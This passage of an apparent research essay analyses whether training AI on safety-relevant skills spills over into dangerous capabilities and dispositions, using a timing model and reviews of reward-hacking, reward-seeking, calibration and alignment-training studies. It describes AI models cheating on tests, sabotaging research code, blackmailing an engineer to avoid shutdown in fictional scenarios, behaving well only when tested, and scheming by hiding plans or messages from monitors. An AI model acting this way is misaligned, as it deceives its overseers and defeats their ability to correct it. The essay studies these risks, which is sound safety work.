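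Without a control group, a flat score can be more informative than a rising one. A rise between two models could come from reinforcement learning, better pretraining, longer reasoning or direct practice. But if a score stays flat despite improvements in all four, none of them can have helped much, unless something else cancelled the benefit. If open-ended judgment really hasn't improved, spillover to it from mathematics and code must be small.

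It isn't clear that models' judgment has stood still. METR's result shows that it was weaker at one point in time, but showing a growing gap would take at least two measurements on the same tasks. "Not one useful design" is also a pass-or-fail result, which hides any progress below the passing mark. Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits on its own, shortly before Mythos Preview produced 181. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier result that coding skill doesn't spread to exploitation would have been wrong within weeks. Open-ended work may improve in the same way, or it may lack the quick, reliable feedback that made exploitation easy to improve.

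AI can be weak at open-ended work and still contribute a lot to AI research. Newsroom America also mentions an earlier, heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Much of that research consists of writing and running code, which models already do well.

### A comparison with the same starting model

Cognition's SWE-2 offers a cleaner comparison than successive model generations because its starting point is known. Cognition took Kimi K3, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for coding, and added more. Scores rose on all four coding tests that Cognition lists.

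| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 | +5.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | +5.8 |

These gains show that targeted training still works on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, far larger than those in the controlled experiments. They don't measure spillover because every test is a coding test. Testing K3 and SWE-2 on the same security, forecasting and open-ended research tasks would show how far a known gain in coding spreads at this scale. Cognition would also have to check its training tasks for security bugs and train a second copy of K3 on something else as a control.

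## Dispositions that spread along with skills

Training a model on one skill can change its dispositions as well as its abilities. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as cheating on a test, admitting doubt or agreeing with the user. A model trained to forecast may become more honest about other subjects too, or it may become better at working out what each grader rewards and producing that. Benchmarks of ability could easily miss either change.

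### How a habit grows without a reward of its own

Reinforcement learning makes whole attempts more likely, so it strengthens whatever successful attempts have in common, whether or not it helped them succeed. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let *s* be the amount of a trait in an attempt, and let ω be the attempt's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that is visible in the text, the average level *T* changes by

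$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.06 and of all others by 0.96. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.06 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.024, so the share that agrees rises from 40% to 42.4%. Small changes like this can add up over a run, which can have hundreds of steps.

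Soubki and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the time. After 100 training steps, the team tested each model on questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong suggestions.

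With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gets more reward by trusting a hint that is right half the time. A stronger model could do the sum itself and would gain less from the hint. The effect might therefore be weak when a frontier model does arithmetic and stronger on problems it finds hard.

The equation closely matched the measured changes, but it can't predict them before training because calculating ω requires the model produced by the training step. It also doesn't explain why a habit learned on one set of questions carries over to another. It does imply that reweighting a model's attempts can't produce a trait that none of them show.

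The same logic may explain why ordinary training can make a model less willing to admit doubt. Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times, saying "I don't know" four times, answering wrongly three times and answering correctly once. GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts −0.38, so it penalizes admitting doubt as much as a confident mistake. The four attempts that gave an answer average +0.38 and the four that abstained average −0.38, so training favors answering even though three of the four answers were wrong.

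This would help explain the drop in abstention that both Damani et al. and Zouak et al. cite. Factual accuracy doesn't have to fall at the same time. In Damani et al.'s HotpotQA experiment, training for correctness alone worsened calibration on other datasets but left accuracy there almost unchanged.

This pressure probably affects refusal of dangerous requests less, because mathematics problems contain no such requests. Training could still weaken refusal indirectly by strengthening a habit of answering everything.

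### Reward hacking that spreads

The best-known evidence of harmful spread comes from a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real coding environments they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, where it cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage research code.

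Ordinary safety training on chat prompts restored good conduct in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the environment was acceptable. With the third remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehavior did not follow. This suggests that the misbehavior spread because of what cheating implied about the model's character. If the instructions permit an exploit, using it is no longer evidence of being the kind of assistant that breaks rules.

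*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 ICML paper, found narrower spread. It used four training environments, each with a different loophole. Without being told to, models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate how sure they were that an answer was correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter an exposed score field. The paper describes the transfer of these exploits as "structured but limited".

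The difference may arise because some of these exploits, such as copying text to raise a score, don't look much like wrongdoing, so learning them teaches a model little about how to behave elsewhere. They were still hard to contain. Other models learned them through supervised fine-tuning on the first model's outputs, and in several cases an exploit lasted longer if a model had learned it through reinforcement learning. Scores on the intended task sometimes held steady or improved as cheating increased, so a developer who watched only those scores could have missed it.

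Bad conduct can also spread from fine-tuning on a single subject. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, fine-tuned an OpenAI model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Its scores on two health evaluations fell by 35 and 30 points, as intended. Its scores also fell by 36, 46 and 27 points on three evaluations of general conduct, none of them about health. On average, scores fell slightly more on the general evaluations (36 points) than on the health evaluations (33 points).

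### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to reason about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it changes its behavior according to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which doesn't require any thought about the grader. For example, a model that always skips difficult software tests is reward hacking, but it may do so from habit. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

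That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because under a good grader a reward-seeking model and an honest one act alike. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders prefer list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The difference between the copies is the "grader gap":

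$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers it, users don't}) - \text{rate}(\text{users prefer it, grader doesn't})$$

If the first copy used list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favor. A model with a general tendency to use list comprehensions would use them equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

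Højmark and colleagues measured this at several points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The grader gap trended upward over the run. In comparisons without the grader, such as users versus OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. So the model had become more responsive to graders in particular rather than more obedient in general.

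The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, and was then given a task it couldn't complete without that tool. In another, it suffered consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Whether the documents described graders as rewarding honesty or as rewarding task completion by any means made little difference for an early version of the model, but a large difference for a late version.

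Højmark and colleagues checked the measure by applying it to models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack rewards. In one of them, the gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86. List comprehensions have nothing to do with cheating, so the training had apparently given the model a broader tendency to do what graders like, at least within programming.

The trend in o3 comes from one training run and may not hold for others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, and its developers may have used less varied tasks. Either of these could explain the different results, as could a weakness in one of the experiments.

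### Why the number of environments matters

The variety of training tasks could strongly affect which dispositions spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more diverse the environments must be for it to take over. The hypothesized boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

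To see why, suppose that a strategy becomes 1% more common with each training step that rewards it, and that a trick specific to one environment starts out 10,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. If a developer trains for 1,000 steps on that environment, both strategies grow by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If the developer spreads the 1,000 steps over 100 environments, each local trick gets only 10 steps and grows by a factor of 1.1. Reasoning about the grader can earn rewards in all 100 environments, so it still grows by a factor of 21,000 and ends up almost twice as common as each local trick.

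Each new training environment, even one for a safety-relevant skill such as forecasting or error-finding, is another place where a model may earn reward by attending to the grader. It also leaves less practice for each habit that works in only one environment.

Training in varied environments should strengthen attention to the grader, but it should also strengthen other habits that help in almost any environment, such as checking one's work and reading the question carefully. Attention to the grader has an advantage over honest work only where the grader rewards something other than good work, so the quality of the graders matters at least as much as the number of environments.

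Forecasting does well by this standard because the outcome of an election doesn't depend on what a grader likes. Tests of error-finding are easier to game. If developers plant the errors, a model can learn what planted errors look like rather than how to find real ones. Conceptual reasoning is the easiest of the three to game, since the score would have to come from a reward model's rating of an argument.

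Some researchers would rather control this tendency than rely on preventing it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving the model a harmless form of reward-seeking in advance. If flawed environments teach the model to hack, the hacking should strengthen that motivation rather than a more dangerous one, such as a wish for long-term power. This is still a proposal, but it resembles the remedy from the Anthropic study, in which permission to cheat changed what the model learned from cheating.

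### Good conduct that spreads

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good conduct spreads. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, that called for traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They then replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and scored its answers to them by how well they showed the trait called for. They compared this model with one trained with the same compute on only ordinary data.

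The model with the new data scored 60.7% on held-out conversations of the same kind, while the model without it scored 40.6%. The model with the new data also did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of conduct, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and three showed a significant decline.

In a stricter test, the 5% contained only health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. Practice at being truthful about medicine evidently reduced cheating in code, since the model scored 40.0% for not cheating on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, against 13.6% for the comparison model.

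The improvement came from the reward, not the conversations themselves. With the original reward, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same prompts but rewarded general helpfulness, it didn't improve significantly on any of them. Changing the reward while keeping the tasks the same also altered the model's judgment in the calibration and counterexample experiments.

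A less reassuring explanation for part of the gain is that the model may have learned that graders like good conduct, since its reward was based on criteria that describe such conduct. A reward-seeking model would then do well on any evaluation it recognized, but could behave differently when it believed nobody was checking. The grader-gap measurement could help distinguish between the two explanations, if someone applied it to these models.

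The results after further training are more encouraging. When Jagadeesh and colleagues gave the model with beneficial training the same bad medical examples as before, the bad conduct stayed mostly within medicine. The model's health scores fell by 31 and 21 points, but its scores on the three evaluations outside health fell by only 8, 7 and 16. The comparison model in this test had not gone through the reinforcement learning stage, so any long reinforcement learning run might have given some of the same protection.

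Safety training can fail to spread to new settings. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which used chat without tools. The training had worked well enough in chat but did not carry over when the model acted as an agent.

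To fix this, Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test, in which the AI could reach its goal unethically but doesn't. They then tried examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning, and finally ordinary chats in which the AI advises a user facing a dilemma. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Anthropic has used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects.

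| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misconduct in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI avoids the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| AI avoids it and gives ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data improved the test score as much as training on the best near-copies of the test, with about 1/28 as much text, even though the advice data never showed the AI itself facing temptation. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of the model's conduct. The near-copies mostly raised the test score without reducing misconduct on the audit. This leaves the developer worse off than before, because they can no longer use the test to detect the problem.

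The advice had to be good for the training to work. In the last step of preparing the data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model generalizes better when it learns the reasons for good conduct along with examples of it.

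Small changes in format also helped. Anthropic added descriptions of tools the model didn't need to its existing reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness and varied the instructions, which substantially reduced misconduct in the agent scenarios. Chat safety training had evidently failed to carry over to agent tasks partly because the model had never been trained to behave well with tools present.

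The documents a model has already been trained on also affect how dispositions spread. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they were meant to have, then gave both identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values so, as with skills, the effect of a training set depends on the model being trained.

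Even so, dispositions usually don't spread broadly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experience of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to try many versions of their data to find one whose effects spread well. Their work shows that careful design can produce broad spread, but a developer's first attempt will probably go more as Lindsey describes.

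### How far dispositions travel compared with skills

Damani and colleagues measured a skill (accuracy) and something close to a disposition (stating honest confidence) on the same datasets, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The table shows the gain in accuracy from ordinary training and the further reduction in calibration error from adding the Brier term to the reward. The last column is the change on other datasets divided by the change on the kind of questions the model trained on.

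| Trained on | Measure | Change in-domain | Change elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | +23.3 | +0.6 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Calibration error | −34 | −25 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Accuracy | +16.8 | +4.7 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | Calibration error | −16 | −24 | 1.5 |

In both experiments, calibration carried over much better than accuracy. This is partly because the untrained model was overconfident about everything, so a general habit of stating lower confidence would help on every dataset, while no equally simple habit would supply the missing facts. But the model also got better at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones, and after HotpotQA training this ability improved almost as much on other datasets as on HotpotQA itself.

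The OpenAI results also support this. The beneficial training raised scores by 20.1 points on the kind of conversation used in training and by 9.1 points on the 53 other evaluations, a ratio of 0.45. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, which also started from a model with extensive post-training, the ratio for mathematical skill was −0.58. The two ratios come from very different tests, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

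Dispositions therefore seem to spread from one subject to another more easily than skills do. A model needs to know some medicine to answer a medical question, but it can apply a habit of admitting doubt, or of cheating, to any subject. Dispositions spread less easily from one kind of situation to another. At Anthropic, safety training in chat twice failed to carry over to agentic tasks, in Claude 4 and in the reward-hacking study, even though the same principles applied in both settings.

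Good dispositions also don't always occur together. When Jagadeesh and colleagues tested OpenAI models on many alignment evaluations, the strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with the 71 to 72% that Ren and colleagues found for capability benchmarks. The two studies used different models and tests, but the difference is large. A model that is honest in one test may still cheat in another. A lab that trains a safety-relevant skill would have to test separately for cheating, overconfidence and reward-seeking, in situations unlike the training.

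## Whether spillover reverses the intended effect

A simple timing model can show how much spillover would cancel the benefit of training a safety-relevant skill early, and how much sooner the danger would arrive even when training speeds up the skill more than the danger. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real skill and a real danger.

### A model of the lead

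Suppose a skill rises by $r_s$ points a year on one test and a dangerous capability rises by $r_d$ points a year on another. A new training environment adds *D* points to the skill and *kD* points to the danger, where *k* is the spillover ratio. The environment saves $D/r_s$ years of ordinary progress on the skill and $kD/r_d$ years on the danger. The skill's lead, the time between its arrival and the danger's, therefore changes by

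$$\Delta\text{lead} = \frac{D}{r_s} - \frac{kD}{r_d}$$

The lead shrinks only if *k* is greater than $r_d/r_s$.

Suppose the skill and the danger both rise by 10 points a year. The skill becomes good enough after 30 more points, and the danger becomes serious after 35. The table shows what happens if the environment adds 10 points to the skill.

| Case | Skill arrives (years) | Danger arrives (years) | Lead (years) |
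|---|---|---|---|
| No new environment | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| *k* = 0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| *k* = 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| *k* = 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| *k* = 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

With a ratio of 0.3, the lead more than doubles, but the danger comes 0.3 years sooner. With a ratio of 1, the lead stays the same and the danger comes a year sooner.

Points on the two tests are different units, but dividing them by the yearly rates converts both into time. If companies neglect the skill, $r_s$ is low and the threshold for *k* is high. At 2 points a year, the skill would need 15 years to gain its 30 points, and the environment would shorten that by five years. The lead would improve by 4.7 years, and the threshold for *k* would be 5. But the danger would arrive after 3.2 years and the skill after 10, which would be too late to protect anyone.

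The calibration experiments gave ratios close to zero, far below the threshold in either example. However, they measured spillover to ordinary question answering, and the ratio for AI research could be very different.

Whether the environment is worth having also depends on the value of time before the danger. If a year of extra lead is worth $v_L$ and an extra year before the danger is worth $v_T$, the environment does more good than harm when

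$$k < \frac{r_d}{r_s} \cdot \frac{v_L}{v_L + v_T}$$

If a year before the danger is worth as much as a year of lead, the limit on the ratio in the main example falls from 1 to 0.5. At a ratio of 0.3, people lose 0.3 years before the danger and gain 0.7 years of lead. That is worthwhile unless a year before the danger is worth more than about 2.3 years of lead.

The value of extra lead, though, depends on how much lead there already is. In their essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny consider deference, a stage at which people leave nearly all safety research and strategy to AIs. They guess that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month of lead over outside threats, such as a reckless competitor. If so, the first month of lead is worth far more than the tenth. Going from 0.5 to 1.2 years would then add little safety, and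 the lost 0.3 years might matter more. But the same environment could decide the outcome if the danger would otherwise have arrived a few weeks before the skill.

### What companies would have done anyway

If a company would have trained the skill just as well before it was needed, an outside group's environment doesn't make anything happen sooner. If the company would have done half of the work, the lead grows by 0.35 years instead of 0.7, and the danger comes 0.15 years sooner instead of 0.3. Both the benefit and the harm are halved, so which one is larger doesn't change.

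How the company uses the effort it saves can change that. Suppose it would have built the whole environment itself, but its engineers now build AI research tasks instead, which add 2 points to the danger. The skill arrives when it would have anyway, but the danger arrives 0.2 years sooner, so the outside group has made the situation worse. If forecasting practice instead takes compute from mathematics and code training that would have done more for AI research, the danger arrives later.

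Greenblatt and Stastny expect commercial pressure to produce a reasonable fraction of the needed improvement in safety-relevant skills. Customers want AIs that can handle tasks whose results are fairly hard to check, and the methods companies develop for this may also help with safety research. But they see little short-term incentive to train good judgment in fields with poor feedback. They think AIs could end up specialized in AI research and a few profitable jobs, and could need to become extremely capable before they are much use for safety. A company may even have a reason to avoid training good judgment, since an AI with good judgment might tell staff that the company is being reckless.

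The model also applies to the speedups of weeks or months that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect. With a ratio of 0.3 and equal rates, getting the skill four weeks sooner brings the danger about eight days sooner. Those eight days would be a small loss if the four weeks fell at a critical time.

### Faster AI research

The calculation treats the yearly rates as fixed, but an AI model that is better at AI research can raise them. With a ratio of 0.3, the skill has 20 points left to gain and the danger has 32. If faster research raises only the danger's rate, a 28% increase would bring the danger's arrival down to 2.5 years and the lead back to 0.5 years. This would cancel the whole benefit, even though the ratio is well below the threshold.

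If faster research speeds up both equally, both rates must rise by 140% before the lead falls to 0.5 years. The danger then arrives after 1.3 years instead of 3.5, so some lead remains, but there are over two fewer years to prepare.

Companies would probably use much of the extra research on tasks with quick, checkable results, which would favor general capability over judgment and alignment. But Greenblatt and Stastny expect additional thinking, relative to additional compute, to help work on judgment and alignment more than work on general capability. If AI makes thinking abundant while compute stays scarce, work on judgment and alignment could speed up more.

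One environment with a small spillover seems unlikely to speed up research by 28%. The doubling that METR reported at Anthropic reflects everything AI contributes there, including nearly all the coding. But small gains in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks, and a successful program would build many environments. The risk is therefore greatest for training that improves the skills an agent needs to carry out a whole research project, such as choosing experiments and noticing when a result is wrong.

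This problem directly affects Forethought's proposal, because the danger Forethought most wants to delay is automated AI research. Its comparison with chess and Go shows that very uneven abilities are possible, but not that a general model will keep them separate. The best-known chess and Go programs played only those games, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for forecasting and for research.

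Forethought's proposal is about international AI projects, which could also lower $r_d$ directly by limiting how much their models practise AI research. An outside group that supplies forecasting tasks cannot set that limit.

### Handing work to a less dangerous model

The case for training conceptual ability depends on how capable AIs are when they take over safety work, as well as on timing. Greenblatt and Stastny want the first AIs that do this to be only slightly more capable than the job requires. Their rough target is the judgment and research ability of top human safety experts. More capable AIs are harder to oversee and, in their view, more likely to scheme, which means hiding their own aims while appearing to cooperate. They particularly want to avoid strong reasoning that people can't read. If weak conceptual ability is holding a model back, a developer that waits for general progress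 to improve it will also get more of these dangerous abilities.

Some supporters argue by comparing models with the same level of conceptual ability. Training that raises this ability lets a company reach the level it needs with a smaller or earlier model. Some of the gain may carry over to scheming, but the company can also skip the general progress it would otherwise have needed. The timing model gives the same result if the danger score measures the ability to scheme.

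| Company's choice | Year of handover | Skill gained | Danger gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new environment, hand over when the skill is good enough | 3.0 | 30 | 30 |
| New environment, hand over when the skill is good enough | 2.0 | 30 | 23 |
| New environment, hand over on the original date | 3.0 | 40 | 33 |

The same training can make the model less or more dangerous, depending on when the company hands over. If it hands over as soon as the skill is good enough, its model is 7 points less dangerous than it would have been. If it keeps to the original date, the model is better at conceptual work but 3 points more dangerous, which puts it only 2 points below the level that counts as serious.

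Supporters of training safety-relevant skills first have a reason to expect partial spillover. To scheme successfully, a model may have to plan without writing its plans down, hide messages in ordinary text or disguise its internal activity from researchers. Practice at judging philosophical arguments doesn't obviously teach any of these skills. This reasoning is plausible, but none of the transfer experiments tested it, and every added training environment could also strengthen reward-seeking.

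The comparison matters most if people have no time to check the AIs' work. Suppose a rival is three months from a dangerous breakthrough, and the safety problems would take human researchers 25 to 125 years. The AIs would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. Supporters think 100,000 copies of an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a human could do this, but not if humans have to understand each step before the next one starts. The company would have to trust its AIs, and a model too weak to scheme well would be safer to trust. These figures are all guesses. With a smaller workload or a longer lead, the company could keep checking the AIs' work and would have less need for an early handover.

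### When the comparison fails

The comparison assumes a company willing to stop at the level of skill it needs. A company that trains as fast as it can until a fixed date gets the outcome in the last row of the table. Greenblatt and Stastny recognize that a company may ignore its AIs' advice to slow down. Its leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no such risk.

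If a company never hands safety work over to AI, it can use only as much of the AI's work as humans can check. A model that is better at conceptual reasoning then adds less to the company's safety work, but any spillover to scheming remains.

The argument also assumes that larger models scheme more. If scheming comes from badly designed training tasks, larger models may scheme less, because they may need fewer examples to learn from, and people could design and grade those examples more carefully. In that case, a company would reduce safety by handing over to a smaller model.

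An early failure is also worse than a late one, because it removes the chance that a competitor will stumble or governments will step in. A company's leaders or a government could use the model's forecasting and strategic reasoning to help plan an illegitimate seizure of power, and they could switch off the safeguards meant to prevent it. The risk of theft, however, favors the early handover, because a thief would get a less capable model.

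A more basic objection is that better conceptual reasoning could cause scheming. A model whose aims conflict with human interests might behave well until it reasons carefully about its goals and notices the conflict. If so, the safest model at any level of general capability would be one that reasons poorly about philosophy. Kutasov and colleagues' results are mild evidence against this, since training Claude on careful ethical advice reduced its misconduct. But their data also taught the model which conclusions to reach, and a model trained to follow arguments wherever they lead might reach different ones.

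It may also be impossible to build a model with good judgment and otherwise modest abilities. Greenblatt and Stastny consider whether safety work requires learning from scarce evidence as efficiently as top human experts do. An AI that could do this might quickly become superhuman, because it could train on far more experience than any person has in a lifetime. They guess that AIs can do the work without learning this efficiently, but they aren't confident. If they are wrong, improving conceptual skill can't make an early handover safe, because the work would also require a learning ability that is itself dangerous.

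Wei Dai has suggested a different benefit, which doesn't require AIs to solve alignment. A model with good strategic judgment might recognize that self-improving AI is too dangerous for now and help people arrange a pause. In the timing model, a pause would push $r_d$ towards zero, which could outweigh a lot of spillover. Dai notes that a misaligned model could use the same judgment to take over.

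### Shared bottlenecks

Critics of this kind of training doubt that the ratio is low for the skills that matter most, because the same weaknesses hold back safety research and AI research. Today's models weigh evidence badly, handle messy conceptual questions poorly and are unreliable on questions with no known answer. Fixing any of these weaknesses could raise both scores by similar amounts.

The critics also doubt that a narrow improvement would stay narrow once other developers learned how it worked. A method that improves philosophical reasoning might also improve a model's choice of experiments if someone applied it to research problems. For example, asking a model to think step by step, which at first looked like a small trick, worked on many kinds of problem and helped to inspire the training of reasoning models. Testing one trained model for spillover would miss this effect, because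 developers would be applying the method to other models.

The evidence on transfer only partly supports the critics. They point to gains in mathematics after training on logic puzzles, but many of those gains came from base models learning to finish their answers and format them correctly. Some critics say they would change their minds if they saw narrow improvements with no general method behind them. Knights-and-knaves puzzles and open-ended forecasting nearly meet that condition, since models improved at them mainly through direct practice. The Brier reward is a mixed case because its effect was narrow, but any lab can apply it to a research agent.

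The critics' argument is most convincing for conceptual reasoning. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training on tasks that are easy to score but require good judgment, such as forecasting or games with uncertain rules. They also suggest running experiments to find tasks that transfer well to the skills they want. They think substantial transfer between different kinds of training is very likely by the time AIs can take over safety work. But if practice at forecasting and games can improve philosophy, it can probably improve research judgment too. The plan needs skills to transfer to alignment research but mostly not to AI research, and nobody has shown that this happens.

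Supporters sometimes reply that outsiders can't speed up the leading labs, which have already spent billions looking for easy improvements. They also say that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because labs have neglected it. These claims can't both be true if conceptual reasoning helps much with AI research, because it would then be an easy improvement that the labs had missed. To keep both claims, supporters have to show that it helps AI research only a little.

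The critics also put a high value on time. Campaigning for a pause, developing ways to verify who is using large amounts of compute, and raising money for new alignment methods all take months or years. AI might speed up some of this work, but a model that is good at political persuasion would help the labs most, because they have the most compute and the best models. If the critics are right, $v_T$ is large in the timing model, and even a small spillover ratio may be too high.

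Safety work may be limited less by models' skill than by whether they can be trusted. If a model can do excellent alignment research but tells its users what they want to hear, nobody can safely rely on it. Suppose researchers will learn how to make a model trustworthy after 3.4 years, regardless of its skills. Without the new environment, the danger arrives after 3.5 years, so they are just in time. With the environment and a ratio of 0.3, the skill is ready after 2.0 years and its lead over the danger more than doubles, but the danger arrives after 3.2 years and the researchers are too late. The critics would therefore rather work on trustworthiness directly, for example by making a model's behavior depend less on whether it thinks it is being tested.

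Greenblatt and Stastny partly agree. They mostly set scheming aside in their essay and assume other work will deal with it. They estimate that for a careful developer with months of lead, most of the remaining risk would come from scheming. On the default path, somewhat more of the risk would come from AIs that lack the alignment, wisdom or competence for the job. Extra conceptual skill would therefore help most at less careful companies, but these are also the least likely to stop early and hand over to a weaker model.

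### Selling environments to labs

The same disagreement affects anyone who builds training environments for sale. Some AI safety researchers fear that most "safety" environments would be general training with a safety label. For example, a company might sell tasks in which a model navigates Wikipedia, on the grounds that they reduce made-up facts. The tasks would also teach the model to search and work through many steps, which labs want anyway.

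Others think that environments for honesty and restraint do more good than harm, partly because they make monitoring easier. Models often misreport whether they have finished a task, so a monitor that flags every false report would raise constant alarms. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 reports are false for ordinary reasons and one hides deliberate sabotage. Even a perfect lie detector would raise 51 alarms, only one of them serious. If training reduces the ordinary falsehoods to five, there would be six alarms, few enough for people to investigate them all. Careless security flaws also make monitoring harder, because a deliberate flaw is hard to recognize among hundreds of accidental ones.

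Honesty may also help safety research more than other AI research. If a model flatters a researcher about a method for faster training, a test run will soon show whether the method works, but there may be no such test for an argument that a system is safe. This reasoning is plausible, though its supporters hold it tentatively.

The environments could also make companies look safer than they are. Public failures might persuade governments to act, and better-behaved models would have fewer of them. Supporters answer that companies would fix embarrassing behavior anyway. Researchers could still provide evidence of the problem by training a version without the honesty tasks, but this would probably attract less attention than a real incident.

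Much of this dispute arises because some tasks, such as navigating Wikipedia, train a skill, while others, such as honest reporting, train a disposition. In the experiments so far, training for honesty and calibration changed conduct across many subjects with little clear effect on ability, so honesty tasks seem like the better choice. They still have a wider kind of spillover, because labs will give more research work to an agent whose reports they can trust.

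### How much acceleration to accept

Some safety researchers argue against avoiding every project that also makes AI more capable. Many safety problems, such as unreliable answers, also make products less useful, so solving them has commercial value. A rule against all such work would exclude much of the most practical safety research and only slightly delay advances in AI capabilities.

For the same reason, the project with the lowest spillover ratio isn't always the best one. A project's total effects on the lead and on when the danger arrives matter more than its ratio. In the timing model, an environment that adds 1 point to the skill and nothing to the danger increases the lead by 0.1 years. One that adds 10 points to the skill and 1 to the danger increases the lead by 0.9 years but makes the danger arrive 0.1 years sooner. Most people would choose the larger project, although its ratio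 is worse.

One rough estimate is that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored their effect on capabilities, overall progress would speed up by less than 1%, or less than 13 days over 3.5 years. The estimate assumes that compute limits progress more than ideas do, and that safety researchers aren't trying to speed up progress.

Opponents answer that work by OpenAI's alignment researchers brought ChatGPT forward considerably, pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. Those researchers helped develop InstructGPT, an earlier model trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Others reply that free public access created most of the excitement, since Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. If they are right, much of the acceleration came from how OpenAI released the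 product, and a more cautious developer could have released it differently.

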